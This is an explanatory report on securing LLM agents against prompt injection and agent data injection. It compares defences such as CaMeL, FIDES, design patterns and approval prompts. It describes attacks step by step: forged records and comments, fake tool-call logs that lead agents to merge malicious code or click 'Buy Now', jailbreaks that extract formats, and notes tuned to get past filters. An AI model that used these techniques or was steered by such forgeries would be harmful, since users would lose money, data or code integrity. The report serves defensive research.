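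Using a better model, the reasoning model o1, recovered some of this loss. FIDES with o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average advantage over the basic agent with checks rose to 16%. When the researchers switched the checks off, FIDES with o1 was only 6.3% behind the basic agent. Most of the remaining loss therefore seems to come from the rules the checks enforce rather than from the planner's trouble with hidden data.

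These tests don't show how well endorsement works. Costa and colleagues left fixed answer formats out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, but the accounts assistant would need them for nearly every invoice.

### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL's planner treats the user's request as trusted, which can be a mistake when the request comes from another agent. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues, including one of CaMeL's designers, demonstrated an attack on three agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent read a database, another sent notifications, and the third, an orchestrator, assigned tasks to both.

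A user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. An attacker had placed an instruction to send the data to an outside email address in the database. The database agent and the orchestrator kept the text in variables, so it had no effect on their plans. The orchestrator then wrote a request to the notification agent that included the summary. The notification agent's planner treated the request as its user's words and added a call that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

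Each agent had followed its rules, but the dirty label disappeared when one agent's data became part of another agent's instructions. Multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, sends the instruction and the data separately. The receiving planner reads "send this summary to Julie" and gets the summary as a variable with its label still attached.

They compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, using five models:

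| Design | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

They ran CaMeL without any security policies, so these results measure only how well it protects the plan. The 0.2% is low, but an attacker who knows about the gap can target it, as in the job applicant attack. Agents also completed fewer tasks with Multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

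A company with only one agent at risk may not need the extra channel. In another test, an attacker planted text to make a database agent open a private database. Running CaMeL on each agent stopped all five attempts, because the attack could work only if the database agent itself changed its plan.

### Simpler designs

Many agents do one job and don't need a planner that can handle any request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that give the agent different amounts of freedom. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read dirty data, that data must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

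| Design | How it works | What an outsider can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing the model chooses |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any results | The content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer | The answer about that document |
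| Dual model | The planner handles dirty data only through variables | The content of the variables |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | The content of the variables and the choice of branch |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before later steps | Steps that run before the removal |

The action selector would suit a help desk assistant that sends customers links to the right page. Context minimization is meant to counter attacks in the request itself, such as those in text a user pasted from a malicious website.

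Map-reduce fits part of the accounts assistant's work. Suppose it has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause a false "yes" and be included in the email, but it can't affect the other files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker could get the same result by putting a fake invoice in the folder.

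Plan-then-execute offers less protection than its name suggests. If the plan is to read an email, search the mailbox and reply, the email can still influence what the agent searches for and what it writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hidden instruction that, without changing the plan, makes the agent look up sensitive information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

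### Asking a person

When a rule blocks an action, the agent can ask a person to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons treated the strict systems unfairly. Those comparisons counted only the tasks that a protected agent finished without help, even though the unprotected agent would need a person's approval for each risky action in any sensible deployment. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how often a person has to step in.

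They also built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Its planner knows the labels and the rules, and it has to explain why it needs to read a variable before it does so. The results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent that asks only when a rule blocks the action | 35.5% | 32.4 |
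| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a test with simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The user's only tasks in WASP were to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which requires reading what strangers have written.

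The approval totals probably underestimate how many requests a real user would see, because they include only tasks that the agent completed. In most of the failed tasks, the agent kept trying actions that the rules had blocked, and a real user would have seen approval requests for some of them. The experiments had no human participants. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the right actions and stop the wrong ones.

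Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an email instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user overlooks a line that an attacker added to the email, the endorsement covers that line as well, and the agent won't ask again. With separate approvals, the user would at least have seen the unwanted action before it happened.

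In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, an approval applies only to the exact call that the person saw. If an employee approves a payment of €1,840 to Brandt, the approval doesn't cover a different amount or a second payment, and the context stays dirty. The system can instead send a temporary copy of the agent to read the dirty data and return one of a few permitted answers. The researchers saw no successful attack in 1,320 protected test runs, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks. One of the two sets of tests was the researchers' own, and the corresponding author works at Archestra, a software vendor.

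Confirmation fatigue can make approval useless. Willison predicted the problem in 2023, and Kolluri and colleagues cite studies of it from 2011 and 2016, before agents of this kind existed. Willison also notes that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged. This evidence gives good reason to expect a problem, but none of it measures how often people approve an agent's harmful actions.

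Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a careful user who checks a draft email won't see data hidden in invisible characters. They also warn against skipping approval for internal messages, which can't leak data outside the company but could ask a coworker to ignore a security alert.

A useful approval request would therefore show where each value came from. For Brandt's invoice, it could show that the account number on the invoice came from an email and differs from the one in the register. An employee can check that discrepancy, which a request like "Allow payment of €1,840?" would not reveal. Kolluri and colleagues expect labels to help with such requests because attackers can't change the labels, but they leave the design to future work.

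Kolluri and colleagues report that in early 2026, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Computer Use and GitHub Copilot relied on people to confirm consequential actions. Copilot's chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for example, could make read-only tool calls by itself but had to ask before making others. Without labels, an agent can't tell a deletion the user requested from one a web page suggested, so it may ask about both.

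When a company adds labels to an existing agent, most of the agent's tools won't supply any. Kravchenko and colleagues' system labels a result from such a tool "unknown" and lets the agent continue. When an action needs clean data, the system applies the company's registered rule for that tool, and blocks the action if there isn't one. The company can then start with the payment tool and label other sources as payments come to depend on them.

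## Clean and dirty fields in the same record

The owners of the accounts assistant labelled supplier emails dirty because anyone who knows the mailbox's address can send email to it. But an email reaches the assistant as a record with several fields, and the sender doesn't control all of them.

| Field | Where the value comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Message number, time of arrival | The mail server | Clean |
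| Sender's address | The sender, but the mail server can check it | Clean if it passes the check |
| Sender's display name | The sender | Dirty |
| Subject, body, attached invoice | The sender | Dirty |

A single label for the whole record is wrong for some of these fields. If the label is dirty, the assistant can't use the address, which a careful employee would check first, to decide whether an invoice came from Brandt. Labeling the record clean lets the assistant rely on whatever a stranger typed in the body.

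*Causality Laundering* (2026) includes a test of the second mistake. A tool looks up a contact and returns a trusted name with an email address that an outsider supplied, and the agent then tries to message that address. A checker that treats the record as one unit allows the message because the address came from an earlier tool result. A checker that labels each field blocks the message but would still let the agent use the name.

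Labels on whole tools are coarser still. In *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a study of agents in web browsers, the software labelled each tool when it was registered. The labels had almost no effect on attacks in the content that tools returned, because that content didn't exist when the software assigned the labels. Attacks in the tools' descriptions succeeded slightly more often with the labels, because the labels marked the attacker's tool as trusted.

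Labelling fields takes more work, and somebody has to decide how to label each email header or part of a document. Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail at this step. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats a missing label as trusted, so a developer who overlooks a field in effect declares it clean.

Even a clean field can contain characters that an outsider chose. Anyone can register a domain that looks like Brandt's and send email from it, and the mail server will correctly confirm the address. Having ordinary code compare the address with the supplier register is therefore safer than having the model judge whether it looks right. *SPILLWAY* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that use tools, takes a similar approach to names. It trusts the identity fields in a trusted tool's results but not the free text. In its tests, the attacker can name a Slack channel,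 but the software stores the name as one whole value, so an address hidden inside it never matches a permitted destination.

### Outside text mistaken for clean data

Software can label every field correctly and the model can still confuse them when it reads the record. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, by Woohyuk Choi, Juhee Kim and colleagues (July 2026), is about attacks that cause this confusion. Its formula for them uses the same notation as its formula for injected instructions, with $I$ for the instructions, $D_T$ for data that the tool or agent generates, $D_U$ for untrusted data and $D_A$ for the attacker's text:

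$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

The left side is the same in both formulas because the attacker can only add text to dirty data. For an injected instruction, the right side is $LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$. The agent treats the attacker's text as part of its instructions and does the attacker's task. In agent data injection, the agent treats the text as clean data and continues the user's task using facts the attacker made up.

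Suppose a stranger sends the accounts assistant an email whose body contains a fake second email that appears to be from Brandt. The model reads this one message as two, so if an employee asks whether Brandt has been in touch, the assistant says yes. Choi and colleagues got both ChatGPT and Claude to name the wrong sender this way. They also got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attribute an ordinary member's Slack message to the channel's administrator.

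### Why a model misreads punctuation

A tool passes a record to the model as text, with punctuation to show where each field begins and ends. JSON, a common format, uses quotation marks and braces. If the body of an email contains a quotation mark, the tool escapes it by putting a backslash in front of it. A parser (the part of a program that reads the format) then always treats the mark as an ordinary character.

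A language model interprets new text by its resemblance to the many examples of records it has learned from, rather than by applying that rule. If part of an email's body looks like the start of another record, the model may well treat it as one, despite the backslash.

An attacker can forge a record for a model without using the correct delimiter, whereas SQL injection requires exactly the right character. In Choi and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.2, forged records succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly ones and 38.8% with dollar signs, which aren't delimiters in JSON. Whether the forged record was complete mattered more. Across six models, complete fake records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for stray fake fields that didn't form a valid record.

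Models are good at writing JSON. *LatentMD* (2026) tested how well models keep track of punctuation in their own output, and every model produced valid JSON at every depth of nesting. But a model's ability to write valid JSON doesn't show that it reads JSON as a parser does.

The attacker has to know which format the agent uses. Anyone can find it by reading the source code of an open-source agent, or by running a closed one and watching its output. Choi and colleagues used a jailbreak to get models to reveal formats that exist only on the developer's servers. Choi told The Hacker News that this had worked, with varying effort, on GPT, Claude and Gemini. A company's small and large models tend to share a format, so an attacker can start with whichever is easier to jailbreak.

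### Attacks on web and coding agents

The first demonstration used a product review to make a web agent click the wrong button. This kind of agent gives the model a numbered list of the page's buttons and text, and keeps a private table that links each number to the real item. The attacker's review imitates a list entry for a "Read More" button but uses the number of the page's "Buy Now" button. When a user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model selects that number to read more, and the agent clicks "Buy Now" and places an order.

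The agents numbered items in sequence, so the attacker could predict the right number. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives each item a random identifier.

In the second demonstration, a developer has an error that other people are discussing on GitHub and asks a coding agent to apply the fix that the project's maintainer recommended. The agents that Choi and colleagues tested generally refused commands from unknown commenters. The attacker exploits this sensible precaution by posting a comment that contains an imitation of another comment, with a maintainer listed as its author. The agent then runs the attacker's command on the developer's computer.

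In the third, a developer asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looks good. The agent first reads the attacker's description of the change, which imitates the agent's own record of a tool call that fetched the code and found a harmless edit. The agent reviews this fake edit, then merges the real, malicious one without opening it. Both of these attacks worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

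In each case the true fact was available outside the model. The web agent's private table linked the number to "Buy Now", GitHub had a record of who really wrote the comment, and the coding agent's program had run only one of the two tool calls. A company could use such facts directly. For example, the program could check its own log before a merge to see whether the agent had fetched the code.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) proposes a defence of this kind for an agent's saved notes. The attack is a note, in ordinary English, falsely stating that the agent has already done a safety step. The researchers first tried a filter that looks for suspicious wording. They gave a language model the filter's list of warning signs and told it after each attempt whether the filter had caught the note or the agent had disbelieved it. The model continued until it had ten notes that got past both, including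 "Source X01 has been processed previously." An agent writes honest notes in the same words, so a filter that rejected this sentence would reject those too, a problem that checking what the agent actually did avoids.

### Tests on six models

Choi and colleagues also tested models outside a full agent. They wrote 157 test cases, 112 in JSON and 45 in a format for web pages. The JSON cases included emails, calendar entries, lists of files and GitHub comments. The questions were simple, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data.

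| Model | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models answered 81% to 85% of the JSON questions and at least 97.8% of the web questions correctly. This accuracy did little to protect them from attack. On JSON, the best and worst models differ by only 12 percentage points.

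The attacker had an advantage on web pages because real web agents don't escape the punctuation in their lists, which let the forgery use exactly the right characters. The web figures are also less precise than they look. Every one is a multiple of one fifteenth, so they may come from as few as 15 attacks per model.

The same test cases served to compare two defences. The first is to add a random ending to the name of each field, so that "author" becomes "author" plus six unpredictable characters, and to tell the model to trust only fields with that ending. If the characters are lower-case letters and digits, the number of possible endings is

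$$36^6 \approx 2.2 \text{ billion}$$

so an attacker who has to write the forgery in advance has practically no chance of guessing the right one. On web pages, the software replaces each item's number with a random identifier, as Atlas does.

Random names cut the attack success rate on JSON to between 0% and 3%, and random identifiers cut it to zero on web pages. An attacker who had the right identifier for a web page still succeeded in 60% to 100% of cases, so the software has to generate new ones each time and keep them from outsiders. The defence barely reduced the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models, but Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 81.2% to 74.1% on JSON. The defence also works only on formats with named fields or numbered items, so it can't protect loosely structured text such as Markdown.

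A random ending works because the attacker can't produce it. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) explains that an attacker can write a plain statement of origin because it is part of the text, much as a fraudster can forge an email header. The paper recommends evidence from outside the text, such as digital signatures and a verified identity for the channel.

*Pincer* (2026), a system that decides which resources an agent may use, applies randomness to the dirty fields instead. It replaces names that outsiders chose, such as misleading filenames, with random-looking tokens. The system can still recognise a file when it reappears, but the name no longer means anything to the model. An ordinary hash, a fixed scrambling of the text, would be less safe because the model's training data may have included hashes of common words, allowing it to reverse them.

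The second defence, character stripping, removes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from dirty fields before the model reads them. The software has to remove many different characters because any of them can fool a model. Attack success rates fell to between 0% and 3% on JSON and between 0% and 26.7% on web pages. But web addresses and file paths contain the same characters, and accuracy without an attack fell to about 70% on JSON and between 67% and 81% on web pages. For the accounts assistant, stripping could damage an invoice link or the name of an attached file.

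### Tests on a complete agent

To test an agent, Choi and colleagues added 108 data injection attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against GPT-5.2. With no extra defence, 49.1% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of AgentDojo's 935 existing attacks with injected instructions.

Whatever protected GPT-5.2 from AgentDojo's injected instructions gave it little protection from forged data. The contrast partly reflects the age of the attacks, since AgentDojo's instructions have been public since 2024 and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.2, whereas the forged records were new. Like other results on fixed tests, the 0.2% therefore doesn't mean that injected instructions are a solved problem.

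Choi and colleagues report the attack success rate and benign utility for the following setups. Progent checks each tool call against a written policy.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL Strict | 0% | 36.5% |

Random field names were much less effective here than in the tests on models alone. The attacks that still worked mostly added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. If a user asks for the total of all recent transactions, the agent adds up everything that looks like a transaction, including one whose field names have the wrong ending. Ordinary code that parsed the list and added up the amounts would avoid this mistake because it would skip the fake item.

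Progent stopped attacks when its policy restricted the argument the attacker had corrupted, and missed the rest. A company could write tighter policies, but it would need to anticipate which values matter for each tool.

Defences against injected instructions barely helped. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier, detected none of the 108 attacks, although it caught about a third of the injected instructions. AlignmentCheck, which uses a model to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, let 94 through. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one. The agent was doing what the user had asked, so the check had little to flag. IsolateGPT, which fixes a plan before the agent reads outside data, still let 40.7% of attacks succeed, because the attacks didn't need to change the plan.

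CaMeL keeps dirty data away from its planner and tracks the label of each value. Choi and colleagues tested three versions of it. In the version without policies, 25.0% of attacks succeeded because the quarantined model misread the forged record and extracted the attacker's value. The policies in the Normal version should have blocked those values, but 23.1% of attacks still succeeded, only two fewer of the 108 attacks. Because of a bug, CaMeL's code did not copy the dirty label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, so the policy check treated the new value as clean. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

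The Strict version also tracks implicit flows, and no attack succeeded against it. Its low benign utility shows that ordinary tasks often depend on dirty data. Some companies may lose less utility than the figure suggests, because Choi and colleagues had extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer as well as its actions. A company that lets its assistant quote a supplier's email to an employee wouldn't need such a broad rule.

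### Approval prompts

The coding agents asked for permission before running the attacker's command or merging the malicious change. Asking didn't help, because the agents had already misread the data when they wrote their explanations. Claude Code described the command as installing a package "as suggested by maintainer", so a developer who had asked for the maintainer's fix would see what they expected. The request to merge gave only the number of the proposed change and didn't describe what the agent had reviewed.

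According to Choi and colleagues, Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but named only the website, not the button or the reason. In *Agent Data Injection*, an article from the Vietnamese technology company FPT IS, the user instead approves a plan before the agent reads the page. The user could not have learned about the "Buy Now" click from either request. FPT IS adds that the model later detected the trick and refused to click "OK" on the confirmation, but the purchase had already gone through.

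A better prompt would take its wording from the software's records. The web agent's private table contained the button's real label, so the software could have written a request to click "Buy Now" without relying on the model. For the forged comment, the software could show the account name that GitHub had recorded, so the developer would see a stranger's name next to the command.

### Fixes and later tests

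The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack works. Choi said at the time that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". No one had publicly reported the attack being used against real victims. According to FPT IS, the team first reported the attack to the companies in January, which would have given them about six months before publication.

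Choi wrote in *Agent Data Injection*, a post on the laboratory's website, that the click attack still worked on the latest models, including Claude Opus 4.8. FPT IS reports the same for Claude Sonnet 5. These demonstrations covered one attack on one product and didn't include success rates, so they can't show whether the newer models fail less often than the ones in the paper.

There is little independent evidence. Promptfoo, a company that tests AI software, credits the figures in its vulnerability database to the original researchers. The closest study to a replication is *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (October 2026), which tests text in a tool's result that imitates other parts of the conversation, including the results of other tools. In AgentDojo's default format, GPT-5.4 did the attacker's task 86.6% as often as when a real user had asked for it, but the attack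 failed on Claude Opus 5.

That attack contains a task for the agent, so it is partly an ordinary injected instruction. Opus 5's resistance to it may not extend to a forged sender or button. But that resistance suggests that a model can learn to tell real structure from an imitation, at least for some formats.

### False content that forges nothing

An outsider can mislead an agent by lying, without imitating anything. A hotel review can be false, and a job applicant with two years of experience can claim ten. The false text sits in the right field, with the right author and a dirty label, and the model correctly reads it as a review or a CV.

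Choi and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss work by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) on CVs with hidden text, such as invented jobs, that is meant to influence a model that screens applicants. The invented job is part of the CV, and the model treats it that way. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, includes cases like this under "data injection", which it defines as malicious data without an explicit instruction. In one kind, the data ends up in an answer or a tool's argument, for example when an agent emails someone a summary of a false news story. In the other, the agent turns the data into instructions. For example, a user asks for help installing a program, and the agent finds a guide on the web and follows its steps because that seems the best way to help.

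Agents are easy to mislead this way. *AdInject* (2025) used ordinary advertising to place misleading adverts on web pages, tailored to what the user probably wanted. Web agents clicked on them in more than 60% of attempts in most scenarios. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gave data-analysis agents false results from their own tools. With a GPT model, the agents completed 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when the results were true. False results lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software around the model, and some agents adopted the false conclusions without checking them.

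A correct label doesn't help the agent decide what to believe, because honest and dishonest authors get the same one. In terms of probability, the label changes the odds that a review is false only as far as false reviews are more likely to carry it:

$$\frac{P(\text{false} \mid \text{dirty})}{P(\text{true} \mid \text{dirty})} = \frac{P(\text{dirty} \mid \text{false})}{P(\text{dirty} \mid \text{true})} \times \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}$$

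Every customer review is dirty, so both probabilities in the middle fraction are 1 and the odds don't change. If a review had a one in five chance of being false before the agent looked at the labels, it still has that chance afterwards.

The agent also cannot ignore dirty data. An employer who asks for a ranking of applicants wants it to depend on their CVs, which are dirty data. Without the dirty fields, the employer's software would have little to rank applicants by except when each application arrived.

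The rules for actions don't solve this problem either. *SPILLWAY* checks where an agent sends things, but the check doesn't cover false text in an answer or in a message to a legitimate recipient. The accounts assistant can use a verified register entry to pay the right supplier and still pay too little because a customer service ticket exaggerated the damage to a delivery.

Clean fields can help an agent a little in judging the dirty fields beside them. Suppose a booking site records whether each reviewer paid for a stay. The site controls that field, so a user who trusts the site can treat it as clean, and an agent could ignore reviews by people who never stayed at the hotel. The hotel's owner would then have to pay for rooms to post false reviews that the agent would consider. But a guest who did stay can still exaggerate, and the owner's friends can book a night.

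To find out whether a claim is true, the agent or its user needs evidence that doesn't come from the person making it. An employer can ask an applicant's former employer about the ten years. Five more reviews of a hotel may add nothing if the same person wrote all of them.
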